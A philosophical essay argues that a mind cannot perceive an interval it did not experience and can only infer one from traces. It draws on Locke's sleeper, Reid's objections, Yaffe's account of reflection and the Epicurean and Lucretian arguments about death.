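# Why unexperienced intervals cannot be perceived from within a mind

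## What would it mean to perceive an interval one did not experience?

An unexperienced interval is a stretch of time during which a subject has no experience. A person who sleeps without dreaming in a sealed room with no clock goes through one, and may wake with no idea whether one hour or ten have passed. Philosophers have long suspected that no mind can perceive such an interval, and that people learn of it only indirectly, from a clock, a witness or their own hunger. Epicurus and Lucretius used this idea in writing about death. John Locke used it to explain where the idea of time comes from. In *Idea of Duration and its Simple Modes*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he remarked that a sound sleeper perceives no time between the moment he stops thinking and the moment he starts again.

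Take the sleeper in the sealed room. The lamp burns at the same strength throughout, the air stays at one temperature and nobody comes in. On waking she remembers lying down, and she sees the ceiling. Assume for the moment that her body gives nothing away either, so that she is no hungrier or stiffer after ten hours than after one. (Real bodies are not like that.)

Crowther and Soteriou (2017), in *Time in the Dream*, point out that a dreamless sleeper keeps many beliefs, including some about time. When she wakes, she doesn't have to relearn that Aristotle died in 322 BC or that today is Sunday. Crowther and Soteriou adapt an example from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy, in which a man falls asleep at 6.00 and wakes at 6.10. If he went to sleep expecting the phone to ring at 6.05, then at 6.05 he may still have a belief about that minute, but he cannot single it out as *now*. He also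 cannot be aware of one moment after another as each becomes present. An interval is unexperienced when this awareness is missing, even if the sleeper's beliefs remain.

Dreamless sleep may not always be an unexperienced interval. Windt (2015) writes in *Just in Time* that philosophers and neuroscientists have long treated experience in dreamless sleep as a contradiction in terms, and she challenges this default view. If some dreamless sleepers do have a bare sense of time passing, their sleep was not an unexperienced interval, and another example is needed, perhaps deep anaesthesia.

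A sleeping brain still regulates breathing, responds to noise and keeps up a daily rhythm. An interval is *inactive* when the system neither experiences nor processes anything, as with a switched-off computer or a language model between two requests, supposing the model has any experience to interrupt. The difference matters because processing can leave traces, while a system that does nothing for an hour may be in the same state at the end as at the start.

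To *perceive* an interval is to be aware of it as it passes, or as part of what one presently experiences. To *infer* an interval is to judge from something present whether it occurred or how long it lasted. The reasoning may be explicit, as when a sleeper wakes to find a candle burnt low and works out how many hours have passed, or so quick and automatic that she doesn't notice it. Either way she needs a *trace*, a present state that depends on whether the interval occurred or how long it lasted. The candle and her hunger are both traces, but only her hunger lets her infer the interval *from within*, using only her own experience and no clocks, witnesses or other outside signs.

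Having no experience differs from experiencing nothing in particular. Suppose the lamp goes out and the woman spends the next hour awake in the dark, with nothing to hear or do. She experiences that hour, and it probably feels long. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James explained boredom as what happens when a person keeps expecting a new impression, none comes, and her attention turns to the passing time itself. James also denied that anyone perceives time with nothing in it. Someone who shuts her eyes and attends only to time still has her heartbeat, her breathing and scraps of words running through her head, and these changes give her the sense of time passing. Crowther and Soteriou make much the same observation about people who lie still in darkness and silence and continue to feel themselves breathe. A dull hour in the dark is therefore a poor model for a dreamless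 one, which passes neither slowly nor quickly for the sleeper.

### Three claims

Three claims about the sleeper are easy to confuse: she cannot perceive the interval while it lasts, she cannot perceive it afterwards, and she cannot tell its length from within.

Almost by definition, a person cannot perceive an unexperienced interval while it lasts, because perceiving an interval requires awareness, and awareness is experience. The only doubt is about what counts as perceiving. A parent who sleeps through traffic and wakes at a baby's cry has evidently processed both sounds, and some psychologists would call that unconscious perception. In that sense, sleepers perceive a good deal, but they are not aware of it.

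The claim that the sleeper cannot perceive the interval afterwards is more substantial, and it may even look wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience and Perception of Time* states that "while an event is still going on, its duration cannot be assessed", and that perceiving duration depends heavily on memory. A listener, for example, finds out how long a note is when it stops. If we always perceive a duration at or near its end, it is fair to ask why the sleeper could not perceive hers on waking.

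Let E(1) be everything in a sleeper's experience when she wakes after one hour, and E(10) everything in it when she wakes after ten. If E(1) = E(10), any judgement about how long she slept that rests on her experience alone will be the same in both cases, so it can be right in at most one of them. She may guess correctly, but she cannot tell from her experience how long she slept. The same reasoning works for any two lengths, and if one of them is zero, nothing in her experience shows that she slept at all. An unconscious body clock might push her towards the right guess, but that pull would itself be a difference between the two wakings, so E(1) would no longer equal E(10).

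Without the assumption about her body, the unqualified claim is false. A woman who wakes very hungry after ten hours of sleep, but only slightly hungry after one, has a trace of the interval in her own experience and may use it to tell roughly how long she slept. She cannot tell the interval's length from within if it leaves no such trace. When there is a trace, the question is whether using it could ever amount to perceiving the interval.

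### The specious present

If people perceive intervals at all, rather than recalling or inferring them, they do so within what James, borrowing from E. R. Clay, called the specious present, the short span of time that some philosophers think people experience at once. All the notes in a bar of a song seem present to the listener, although the early ones are over. James compared the experienced present to a saddle with some breadth, from which we look both ways into time. On his account, we feel a short interval as a whole, with its two ends in it, rather than feeling one end and then the other and inferring that time passed between them. Once an event has dropped out of this span, recalling it is, in his words, "an entirely different psychic fact" from perceiving it.

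James put the core of the specious present at about a dozen seconds, with a vague outer limit of perhaps a minute. He took the dozen from laboratory work by Dietze, whose subjects could take in forty strokes of sound, 0.3 seconds apart, as a whole if they grouped them in fives or eights. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present*, such experiments measured how accurately people could recall a rapid series after hearing it, not whether they were still hearing it. The entry suggests a simple test in which you clap three times, about a second apart, and ask whether you are still directly aware of the first clap when the third one comes. Most people will say no. The few philosophers who have offered a figure put the span between about 0.3 and 1.5 seconds. Some psychologists go up to two or three seconds, or even five, though *The Specious Present* questions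 whether their experiments measure the same thing.

The exact length of the specious present hardly matters for the sleeper. Even James's vague minute is far too short to hold an hour of sleep, so she cannot wake and find both ends of her sleep inside one present. But the length matters for brief lapses. If someone's experience cuts out for a fifth of a second, both edges of the lapse could fall within a specious present of one second, so the length of the lapse alone does not prevent her from perceiving it. Showing that she cannot perceive it requires a further premise about what the specious present can contain.

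### The argument in steps

With the terms fixed, the case against perceiving an unexperienced interval runs as follows.

1. Perceiving an interval as it passes requires experience during it. During an unexperienced interval the subject has none.
2. Remembering an interval from within requires that the subject's experience of it left a record. She had no experience of it, so there is no such record.
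3. Her specious present, when experience resumes, contains only what she experiences, and a past absence of experience is not something she can experience.
4. So anything available to her that bears on the interval is a trace of some other kind, such as hunger, a clock or a witness.
5. Arriving at the interval from such a trace is inferring it, never perceiving it.
6. Therefore she can infer that the interval occurred, and perhaps how long it was, but she cannot perceive it.

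The premise about memory follows the classical causal theory of C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, which Kourken Michaelian and Sarah Robins describe in a 2018 survey. On this theory, a person remembers a past event only if he now represents it and experienced it at the time. Later theorists have moved away from the classical account, so the requirement of earlier awareness now has to be argued for, as Openshaw does in *(In defence of) preservationism and the previous awareness condition*. But even if the requirement is too strict and people can sometimes remember what they were never aware of, it is hard to see how this helps the sleeper. She could picture a night in a sealed room from what she knows of nights and rooms, but nothing in the picture would come from her having slept ten hours rather than one, so it would not give her the interval from within.

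Memory complicates the contrast between records and traces, however. Christoph Hoerl, in a reference entry on the philosophy of memory, distinguishes a person who remembers an event from one who can describe it only because of a diary entry. Something other than the diary grounds the rememberer's ability to describe the event, and Hoerl finds it hard to say what without bringing in a memory trace. If remembering requires such a trace, it also depends on a present state that the past has left behind. Unlike hunger or a diary, though, a memory trace comes from the subject's own experience of the event. The sleeper has such traces from lying down and from waking up, but none from the time between.

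A person may well notice that she has no memories of an interval, but that is different from remembering an absence of experience. A patient whose sedative blocked memory without putting him to sleep may have chatted through the whole operation, yet afterwards he finds the same gap in his memory as a patient who was unconscious. "I was not experiencing anything" is therefore a conclusion drawn from the gap, and it is sometimes mistaken.

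Two steps are more vulnerable. One is the premise that a past absence of experience is not itself something to be experienced (step 3). People do seem to experience absences, such as the silence when music stops, so perhaps someone coming round can sense that there was no experience. But the listener was awake for the silence. The critic needs an experience, had on waking, of the earlier lack of experience, and the lack doesn't produce one merely by having occurred. Dennett (1992), in *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, uses the blind spot to distinguish getting no information from getting the information that something is missing. Each eye has a patch without receptors, large enough by a figure he quotes to cover ten full moons in a row, yet nobody sees a hole there. On his explanation, the brain has no mechanism that expects information from that patch, so nothing registers its failure to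 arrive. He thinks that consciousness in general is discontinuous and only seems continuous.

This is good evidence that gaps go unnoticed by default, but it does not show that they must. On Dennett's account, the blind spot goes unnoticed because nothing in the visual system expects input from it, so a system with the right expectations might register a lapse. Its subject might then have an immediate impression of having been away. The defender would answer that this impression comes from a trace, the mismatch between what the system expected and what it got, which moves the dispute to the other weak point.

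Step 5 is the premise that using a trace is never perceiving. But all perception works from present effects of things that have already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports estimates that a stimulus takes between 60 and 500 milliseconds to reach experience, so anyone who sees a shooting star sees it slightly late, through its effect on her eyes. Nobody concludes that she merely infers the shooting star, so depending on a present effect cannot be what makes something an inference.

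The defender needs another way to tell perception from inference, and the natural candidate is what the subject is aware of. The stargazer is aware of the shooting star, not of the state of her retina, whereas the sleeper is aware of being hungry and infers that hours have passed. This seems right for hunger and candles, but less clearly right for a woman who wakes with the impression that it is late and can't point to any hunger, light or stiffness that gave her the idea. Her impression may be an automatic inference. But if an impression counts as inference simply because it depends on a trace, the premise becomes true by stipulation, and the conclusion is more about the word "perceive" than about minds. To avoid this, the defender needs a distinction between automatic inference and perception that someone could apply to the waking woman without having decided her case in advance.

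## Why did Locke think that duration is lost when ideas stop?

People told stories about sleepers who lose time long before Locke wrote about them. In *Physics, Books III and IV* (trans. Edward Hussey, 1983), Aristotle mentions a legend about men who slept in the sanctuary of the heroes in Sardinia and woke believing that no time had passed. He explains that they joined the later "now" and the earlier one into one, leaving out the time between because they had not perceived it.

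For Aristotle, a "now" is a boundary between past and future. He thinks people notice time when they distinguish an earlier now from a later one and take something to lie between them. The Sardinians had one now when they fell asleep and another when they woke, but took the two for one. A change in the mind is enough for people to tell two nows apart. A man lying in the dark with nothing acting on his body will still think some time has passed if his thoughts have changed.

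Aristotle was asking what time is, and he concluded from cases like these that there is no time apart from change. The legend does not support so much. By his own account the sleepers missed something, so time went by whether they noticed it or not. At most, people who notice no change notice no time. (A kinder reading is that the sleepers are only where his inquiry starts.)

Locke used the same kind of example, a sleeper, for a narrower purpose: to explain how people get the idea of duration. He never doubted that time passed while the sleeper slept.

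### The argument from sleep

Locke traces all our ideas to sensation, which gives us ideas of things outside us, and reflection, which is the mind's notice of its own operations. Duration seems hard to explain this way, since we can't see or touch it. In *Idea of Duration and its Simple Modes*, Locke derives it from reflection. He says that while we are awake, a train of ideas, which include sensations as well as thoughts, runs through our minds. Reflecting on this train gives us the idea of succession, and we call the distance between any two ideas in it duration. Since we know that we exist while we are thinking, we can then speak of our own duration and that of anything that exists alongside our thoughts.

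Locke's evidence comes from sleep. Whether a man sleeps soundly for an hour or a month, the stretch between his last thought and his next one "seems to him to have no distance". But if he dreams, he has a sense of duration, and of its length, during the dream. He is asleep in both cases, so sleep alone cannot explain why he loses his perception of duration when he doesn't dream. Locke concludes that he loses it because he has no succession of ideas.

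The sun, the stars and the tides continue to move around the sleeper, but he perceives no duration because their motion produces no ideas in him. Locke also describes a man becalmed at sea on a clear day, out of sight of land, who may look at the sun, the water or the ship for an hour without seeing any of them move. If he has been thinking during that hour, he will still find succession in his own thoughts.

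Some numbers, which are not Locke's, illustrate the point. Suppose a woman's ideas appear at times t(1), t(2), t(3) and so on. The real time between idea *j* and idea *k* is t(*k*) − t(*j*), but if she has only the train of ideas to go by, she can count only the steps between them, *k* − *j*. While she is awake and her ideas arrive at a steady one per second, her count matches the real time. If she falls asleep after idea 60 and wakes eight hours later to idea 61, the real time between those two ideas is 28,800 seconds, but she counts one step, the same as between any other two consecutive ideas.

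This account of waking time works only if the train of ideas keeps a fairly regular pace, which Locke offers as a guess. He compares our ideas to the pictures inside a lantern turned by the heat of a candle, and supposes that in a waking man they can't go much faster or slower than they do. We then judge every other succession by this train. On this view, we don't see the hand of a clock move because other thoughts occur between perceptible changes in its position.

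Locke adds two cases in which the man is awake. In the first, he thinks very hard about one thing, takes little notice of his passing ideas, and afterwards believes less time has gone by than really has. In the second, if he could keep a single unvarying idea in his mind, with no other following it, he would lose the time as completely as the sleeper does. Locke doesn't believe anyone can hold one idea in this way. He invites the reader to try it with a shape or a patch of white, and expects other thoughts to come however hard the reader resists them.

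The imaginary man with one idea is having an experience the whole time, so if Locke is right about him, perceiving duration requires experience that varies. The argument that unexperienced intervals cannot be perceived needs only the weaker premise that someone with no experience at all perceives no duration. A critic may therefore reject Locke's view of this man while accepting what Locke says about the sleeper.

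### What is lost, and what runs on

Locke claims that people perceive duration only while ideas succeed one another in their minds, and that they get the idea of duration by reflecting on this succession. As proof of both claims, he points out that people don't perceive duration during dreamless sleep. We see no colours in the dark, but it doesn't follow that we get the idea of colour by reflecting on light. Similarly, a succession of ideas might be necessary for perceiving duration without being the source of the idea.

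Locke disagrees with Aristotle about duration itself. *Idea of Duration and its Simple Modes* distinguishes duration from the measures we use to judge its length. For Locke, duration goes on in one constant, uniform course whether or not anyone is having ideas, so the hour a sleeper leaves out of his reckoning still passes. It also does not depend on moving bodies. In the preceding chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (2004 in Jonathan Bennett's modernised edition), Locke assumes nobody will deny that God could stop every body in the universe and keep it still for as long as he pleases. He is arguing there for the possibility of empty space, but the supposition makes sense only if time can pass while nothing moves.

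This is why Locke can say that the sleeper works out afterwards how long he slept. Someone who has gained the idea of duration from his waking thoughts can apply it to times when he was not thinking, just as someone who has gained the idea of extension from seeing and touching bodies can apply it to places where he sees and touches nothing. The sleeper has observed that days and nights are regular, and he supposes that they continued in the same way while he slept, so he can, as Locke puts it, "make allowance" for the night. He infers the interval, relying on both the regularity he has learned and the assumption that it held in his absence.

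Locke uses another example to explain how people can measure a time they did not observe. He says we can time a candle that burned last night by the shadow on today's sundial, even though the flame and the moving shadow never existed together. Saying that the candle burned for an hour means that, if the sun had been shining on the dial, the shadow would have moved from one hour line to the next while the candle burned. The sleeper estimates the length of the night in the same way, by judging how far a familiar process would have run.

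The sleeper's estimate of how much time has passed can be wrong, but Locke thinks this is true of every measurement of time. We can lay two lengths of cloth side by side, but we can't bring back the last hour to compare it with this one. Even with a pendulum, he argues, we cannot be certain that two successive swings take equally long, because we don't fully know what drives the pendulum, and the air around it is always changing. The sleeper's estimate is therefore the same kind of judgement as a waking person's use of a clock, although the waking person also has the train of his own ideas.

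### Adam and Eve's missing day

The sleeper can allow for the time he slept only if something on waking shows him how far the regular process has gone. Locke imagines Adam and Eve when they were the only people in the world. If they had slept for a full twenty-four hours instead of their ordinary night's sleep, he says, they would have lost that day and left it out of their account of time for ever.

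Twenty-four hours suits Locke's purpose because the sun returns to nearly the same place each day. A sleeper can tell from the sun only how long she slept beyond any whole days, so eight hours of sleep looks the same as thirty-two. If Adam and Eve lay down at sunset and slept for twenty-four hours, they would wake at sunset, with the sky much as they left it. It also matters that they were alone, because nobody else was awake to keep count.

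"Irrecoverably" is too strong, because Locke himself argues in the same chapter that people could keep time without the sun, using any event that recurs at regular intervals, such as the flowering of a plant, the arrival of certain birds, or the sense of hunger or thirst. Adam and Eve would presumably have woken up very hungry. The moon would also have risen nearly an hour later than on the evening before. If they were careful, they might have worked out that a day was missing, or become suspicious some weeks later when the new moon came a day earlier than their count predicted.

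So Locke's example shows less than he claims, but it is still useful. The day would be missing from Adam and Eve's account for ever if it left no trace, but Locke has removed only some of the traces. They could infer the day from any that remained, such as hunger. They still would not remember it as they remember the afternoon before, and the train of their ideas would still run straight from one sunset to the next.

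### Does the sleeper really have no ideas?

Locke says that everyone can test his claim about sleep on himself. But nobody can check during sound sleep whether ideas have stopped. A person can only report how things seem on waking, and the hymn writer and logician Isaac Watts, in *Remarks on Mr. Locke's Essay*, saw that this allows another explanation of why the night seems short. Ideas may continue all night but vanish almost as soon as they form. The sleeper would then wake with nothing to remember, and the night would seem as short as if he had had no ideas.

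Watts supports this with a case of lost memory. If a man suddenly forgot everything he had done in the last month, his most recent memories would be of what he did before it. Watts believes those older actions would seem hardly more than a few days old to him. The man was awake for much of the month and had many ideas during it, but the month seems shorter to him because he has forgotten them.

Locke's comparison between dreams and sound sleep cannot settle whether a sound sleeper has no ideas or forgets them. A waking man gets a sense of length only from the dreams he remembers, so a night of forgotten dreams would seem to him like a night of sound sleep. Locke anticipated this objection earlier in the *Essay*, where he finds it hard to believe that a man could be busy thinking one moment and, awake the next, recall none of it. This reply is weak because many people have woken from a vivid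 dream and soon forgotten it.

Watts's objection seriously weakens Locke's evidence. If forgotten ideas would leave the same impression as no ideas, the sleeper's impression does not prove that her ideas stopped, just as the sedated patient's missing hour does not prove that he was unconscious. But the objection does not weaken the claim about unexperienced intervals, and even slightly supports it. The man in Watts's example cannot look back on a month he lived through, because he has no record of it. A person who had no experience during an interval also has no record of it, because there was nothing to remember.

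The man's last remembered actions seem a few days old, which is awkward for the example because Locke's sleeper finds no distance at all between falling asleep and waking. Watts does not explain why they seem that old. Perhaps he thought that even the most recent memories would have faded somewhat, and that the man would judge their age by their faintness. The fading would then be a misleading trace of the lost month.

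The German philosopher G. W. Leibniz went further than Watts and held that the mind never stops perceiving, even in dreamless sleep. His reply to Locke's *Essay*, *New Essays on Human Understanding* (2005 in Bennett's modernised text), relies on perceptions too small for us to be aware of. Mild appetite, for example, already involves a slight disturbance that we do not notice, and the same disturbance becomes the discomfort of hunger when it grows strong enough. Warmth, similarly, results from many tiny motions that we cannot pick out one by one.

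Leibniz's theory differs most plainly from Locke's on sleep. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, he distinguished having perceptions from being conscious of them, and compared the states of the lowest monads (his name for mind-like substances), which lack all sensation and consciousness, to our own in a stupor or a dreamless sleep. In his preface to the *New Essays*, he argues that we must have perceptions in sleep, because a loud noise could never wake us unless we had some perception of its beginning, when it was still small.

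If Leibniz is right that the sleeping mind has unnoticed perceptions, Locke is wrong to say that it has no succession of ideas, at least if such perceptions count as ideas. For Locke they don't, because he thinks that nobody can have an idea without being aware of it. But Leibniz agrees that the sleeper is unaware of these perceptions, so they are not experiences in the relevant sense, and the interval is still unexperienced. If they are instead very faint experiences, a defender of the claim that unexperienced intervals cannot be perceived from within a mind needs an example other than dreamless sleep. The same would be true if dreamless sleepers had a bare sense of passing time.

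Leibniz thinks that tiny perceptions add up and influence what we do without our knowing it. When we turn left or right at the end of a lane with no idea why, he believes that unnoticed stimuli have affected which way we went. If such perceptions accumulated through the night, a woman might wake with the impression that it is late, without knowing where that impression came from. Locke's theory doesn't allow for this, because he thinks she can judge the length of her sleep only from something she notices. Experiments would have to show whether real sleepers have this impression, and even if they do, it would depend on a trace left by those perceptions.

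### Reid's objections

David Hume accepted most of Locke's account. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he agreed that we form the idea of time from the succession of our ideas and impressions, and that a man in a sound sleep is unaware of time. He added that the parts of time do not exist together, so an unchanging object, which gives us only impressions that do exist together, cannot give us the idea of time. In his view, time never appears to the mind by itself. He went further than Locke in denying that we have any genuine idea of a time in which nothing changes.

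The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought Locke's account was the wrong way round. In his essay *Memory* (1785; Bennett's modernised text, 2006), Reid credits Richard Price with the main point. For one idea to succeed another, it must come later, and "later" already involves duration. We therefore cannot get the idea of duration from the idea of succession, which already depends on it.

Reid sharpens this by dividing the train of ideas into its smallest parts. He calls the distance between one idea and the next an element of duration. If ten elements together have duration, each must have some, since nothing with duration could consist of parts that have none. But there is no succession of ideas within a single element, so Reid concludes that we have a conception of duration that does not involve succession. We may measure duration by counting our thoughts, as we measure length in inches,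 but in both cases we need a notion of what we are measuring before we can measure it.

Reid uses a similar argument against Locke's example of a waking man with only one idea. He says that if a single idea seemed to have no duration, then no number of ideas could seem to have any, just as adding zeros together never gives more than zero.

This last argument assumes that apparent durations add up as real ones do, but they needn't. A handful of sand is easy to feel in the palm, though each grain may be too light to feel. Locke comes close to saying the same about ideas. He defines an instant as the time that one idea takes up in the mind, in which we perceive no succession, and he calls it a part of duration. So he agrees with Reid that each element lasts for some time, and denies only that we perceive it lasting.

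The claim about origins is harder for Locke. Even if he can explain why an instant seems to have no length, he still has to explain how we come to think that it has some.

Reid's analysis would not help a sleeper perceive her sleep. In his scheme, the distance between her last idea at night and her first in the morning is a single element, since one idea directly follows the other. That element may last eight hours, and the next less than a second. Reid has shown that the long element has duration, but his analysis gives her no way to tell it from the short one. Someone could accept everything he says about the origin of the idea of duration and still agree that the duration of her sleep is lost to her.

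Reid also disputes Locke on how time feels to people who are awake. He takes Locke's theory to imply that time seems long when our ideas come quickly and short when they come slowly, and he thinks the reverse is closer to the truth. A man in pain can hardly think of anything else, and the more the pain fills his mind, the longer the time seems. In lively company, ideas come quickly and the evening seems short. James's view that time drags in boredom because we attend to its passing favours Reid here.

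This raises a problem for Locke that Reid does not mention. Locke approaches the sleeper by degrees. A thinker who notices few ideas loses some of the time, a man with one idea would lose all of it, and sleep seems to be the end of the series. If having fewer ideas can make an hour seem longer, there is no such series, and we cannot extrapolate from people who are awake to the sleeper. The claim about the sleeper has to rest on the simpler fact that she has no experience during the interval, and so nothing that could seem long or short to her.

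Reid thinks that nobody can remember an event distinctly without believing that some time, long or short, has passed since it. This implies that Locke overstates his case, because a sleeper who wakes and remembers lying down must believe that some time has passed since then. But any amount of time, however short, would fit that belief. She would have the same belief if she had lain down a moment ago and never slept, so the belief does not show her that there was an interval without experience, let alone how long it was.

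### From a succession of feelings to a feeling of succession

Locke's account also leaves a gap between having one idea after another and being aware that one came after another. As James wrote, "A succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". If a man hears a bell and then a whistle, and has entirely forgotten the bell by the time he hears the whistle, he has had two experiences in order without experiencing their order. To be aware of the order, he must somehow have both in mind together.

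Locke partly recognizes that having a train of ideas is not enough to give someone the idea of succession, because he derives that idea from *reflection* on the train. But he says little about how the reflection works. Reid argued that it must include memory, since nobody can attend to a sequence of past ideas without remembering them. He thought that, strictly speaking, we are conscious only of what exists now, and a succession cannot occur within a single point of time.

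James's remark makes it harder to argue that the sleeper might perceive her sleep. She has one experience at night and another eight hours later, in the morning, but that does not make the eight hours part of either experience. Even if she holds both in mind together and is aware that one came first, she learns only their order, not how much time passed between them.

Yaffe (2011), in *Locke on Consciousness, Personal Identity and the Idea of Duration*, tries to supply the missing account of reflection. He begins with Locke's example of a cannonball that crosses a room and takes off part of a man's body. The ball must strike one wall before the other, yet Locke believes that the man would perceive no succession in the sounds or the pain. Yaffe compares the senses, on this view, to a camera with a slow shutter. A photograph of the cannonball would show a streak across the room, and the senses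 similarly combine everything that happens within a short interval into one idea, with no order in it.

If reflection worked only in this way, it could never reveal succession in our thoughts. Following our thoughts smoothly, one at a time, would not be enough either, because we would never have two together to compare. Yaffe therefore proposes that reflection does both. It gives us one idea of the whole batch of thoughts we have just had, and a second, moving idea that runs through the batch in order, which he likens to a spotlight travelling along the streak in the photograph. Both ideas also present us to ourselves as thinking, and since we cannot help taking the two thinkers for one, we get the idea of a self that lasts through the change. Yaffe admits that he knows of no passage in which Locke explicitly says this. He argues that Locke needs some such difference between reflection and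 sensation.

Yaffe then applies the account to a man with an extreme form of narcolepsy, who is awake for three seconds, unconscious and dreamless for one, awake for another three, and so on. When the man wakes at second 4, he has one idea of the whole batch of thoughts from the first three seconds, and his moving idea is at the start of that batch. He would have been in exactly this condition at second 3 if he had never lost consciousness. When he reflects, he finds no sign of the missing second, and he gets the idea of his own continuous existence just as other people do. Yaffe thinks that ordinary sleepers differ from this man only in how long they are awake and asleep.

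In a note, however, Yaffe questions why, in his own example, the man's batch at second 4 should contain his thoughts from seconds 0 to 3. If reflection covers the last three seconds, it should reach back only to second 1, and so cover two seconds of thought and one second without any. Yaffe's account works only if the thoughts are stored until the man is awake to receive them.

The doubt identifies where a lapse might show up, but a batch that covers one empty second does not by itself make the man aware of that second. It contains fewer thoughts than usual, as would a batch from three waking seconds in which he was thinking slowly. To tell the two apart, he would need something in him that kept time during the lapse, or at least registered afterwards that a second's worth of thought was missing. In Locke's theory, the mind keeps time only by its train of ideas, which stopped for that second.

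## What do Epicurus and Lucretius establish about non-experience?

Locke's sleeper wakes up and can work out how long he slept. The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) wrote about the dead, who never wake. To free his followers from the fear of death, he argued that death is nothing to us because the dead feel nothing. Lucretius, a Roman poet of the first century BC, put the argument into verse and added his own examples. Several of these bear more directly on time without experience than anything that survives from Epicurus.

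### Epicurus's argument

Epicurus, in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, reasons that good and evil imply awareness, and that death takes away all awareness. He put the same argument into the second of his Principal Doctrines, a list of forty maxims that the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925), copied out at the end of his account of Epicurus. In that version, a body that has broken up into its elements has no feeling, and what has no feeling is nothing to us. As premises and conclusion:

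1. A dead person is aware of nothing.
2. Something is good or bad for a person only if it involves his awareness.
3. So being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who is dead.

The first premise is about experience and the second is about value. A believer in the afterlife could accept the second and deny the first, while someone who thinks that a secret betrayal harms its victim would do the opposite. Only the first premise matters for whether a mind can perceive an unexperienced interval.

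Translators have sometimes blurred the difference between what lacks sensation and what cannot be sensed. The version at the top of EpicureanFriends' *Doctrine 2*, a web page that collects translations of the maxim, ends by saying that what "cannot be sensed" is nothing to us. On that reading, an odourless poison would be nothing to us. Warren (2001), in *Lucretius, Symmetry Arguments, and Fearing Death*, prints the Greek and translates it as "what has no sensation", which describes a corpse rather than the things a living person fails to notice.

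Epicurus supports the claim about experience with his physics. He held that a person is a compound of body and soul, both made of atoms, and that sensation ends when the compound breaks up. Unexperienced intervals would go unperceived even if this physics were wrong, because the reason the experience is missing makes no difference.

The *Letter* also argues separately that while we exist, death has not come, and once it has come, we no longer exist. (Wittgenstein's remark that death is not an event in life is similar.) On this argument, the dead miss everything because they no longer exist. This cannot explain why a sleeper misses the night, since she exists throughout it and misses it because she is not aware.

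The best-known modern reconstruction of Epicurus's argument is Rosenbaum's *How to Be Dead and Not Care* (1986). Rosenbaum distinguishes dying, which can hurt, from being dead, which he takes to be Epicurus's subject. He then argues that a state of affairs is bad for a person only if that person can experience it at some time, and that people can experience only what begins before their deaths. Being dead does not begin before death, so nobody can experience it, and it is therefore not bad for anyone who is dead.

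Rosenbaum defends the middle step by appeal to causation. He says a person can experience something only if it affects them, and effects come after their causes, so the person must still exist once the thing has begun. Being dead doesn't meet this condition, but a night's sleep does, because it begins while the sleeper is alive and leaves her hungry. Rosenbaum even allows a weak sense of "experience" in which a man experiences low-level radiation that he never notices, and in that sense the sleeper experiences her whole night. His reconstruction therefore explains why the dead don't experience being dead, but it doesn't apply to sleep, as Epicurus's simpler appeal to awareness does.

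### The war before we were born

In *Munro’s Lucretius Book III*, a Victorian prose translation of the third book of *De Rerum Natura*, Lucretius first argues from a war that took place before his readers were born (lines 830–842). They felt no distress when the Carthaginians attacked from every side and nobody knew which people would rule the world. In the same way, he says, nothing will be able to stir our senses once we are dead, even if the earth mingles with the sea and the sea with the sky.

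Lucretius's example is useful because he chose the largest events he could think of. A world war made no more impression on people not yet born than a quiet afternoon would have. Their failure to perceive it therefore can't be explained by too little happening to get their attention. No amount of activity produces perception in someone who has no experience.

Lucretius's readers knew about the war from histories, monuments and family stories, which let them work out when it began and how long it lasted. They inferred the interval from these traces rather than perceiving it.

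Warren asks whether Lucretius means that the time before our birth was nothing to us *then* or that it is nothing to us *now*, when we look back on it. He argues from the tenses of the Latin verbs that Lucretius means the former. On this reading, we felt nothing before birth and will feel nothing after death. Warren admits that this adds little to Epicurus's maxim. The example therefore supports only the claim that nobody perceives an unexperienced interval while it lasts, which was never seriously in doubt. It leaves open whether somebody could perceive one afterwards.

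### A pause in life

In lines 843–861 of *De Rerum Natura*, Lucretius considers whether we could perceive a gap in our existence after coming back from it. He supposes that long after our deaths, time puts our atoms back in their present order and gives us life again. He thinks that even this would not concern us, because our self-consciousness would have been interrupted. He also thinks our atoms have probably been in this order before, because past time is so vast and matter moves in so many ways. We can't remember that earlier life, he says, because of an "interposed pause of life" (Lucretius, 1916, trans. William Ellery Leonard).

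These reassembled people remember nothing of their earlier life, so they have no reason to suspect a gap, whereas a sleeper remembers lying down and can at least ask how long ago that was.

Lucretius's claim that the memories would be lost is a little surprising. If memory depends on the state of a body's atoms, a woman whose atoms returned to exactly the state they were in when she was sixty should seem to remember being fifty-nine. Lucretius may be thinking of atoms that return to the order they had at birth. Or he may think that memory depends on their motions as well as their order, since he says that the motions have wandered far from the sensations they used to produce.

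We can remove the doubt by stipulating that everything returns, order and motions alike, to the state of her last waking moment. Now she seems to remember that moment, and her next thought follows straight on from it. Her atoms are in this state whether they lay scattered for a year or for a million years, so, if her surroundings are also the same, her experience on waking is the same too. This is the argument about the sleeper in the sealed room over again, except that nobody now has to pretend that she wakes without hunger. The exact copying of her earlier state guarantees it. If she is the same person as before, she has an unexperienced interval behind her that she can't detect from within. (If she is someone new, she has no interval behind her at all, only false memories.)

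Lucretius infers such pauses from the length of past time and the variety of atomic motion, not from any trace they left. His argument would be just as good whether our last pause had lasted a thousand years or ten million, and even for someone whose atoms had never met before. So it gives us some reason to think that such pauses occur, but no way to find out about any particular one.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, notes that people like the idea of being frozen and revived because, from within, they can regard it as a continuation of their present lives. Three hundred years that look dormant from outside could be, for the subject, "nothing more than a sharp discontinuity in the character of his experiences".

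The discontinuity the man notices comes from the change in his surroundings. He doesn't perceive the gap itself and has to infer the years. He closes his eyes in one room and opens them in another, among strangers, and everything seems to have changed suddenly. He would have felt the same jolt if the same strangers had woken him in the same room after thirty years, and he might have felt none if someone had kept his old room exactly as it was.

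### The spectator beside the corpse

In lines 870–893 Lucretius describes a mistake of the imagination. A man complains that after he dies his body will rot, burn or be eaten by wild animals, but insists that he doesn't expect to feel any of it. Lucretius doesn't believe him. He says the man unknowingly imagines that something of himself survives. The man pictures himself standing beside his corpse and attributes his own feelings to it. But when he is really dead, there will be no other self still alive to grieve for him.

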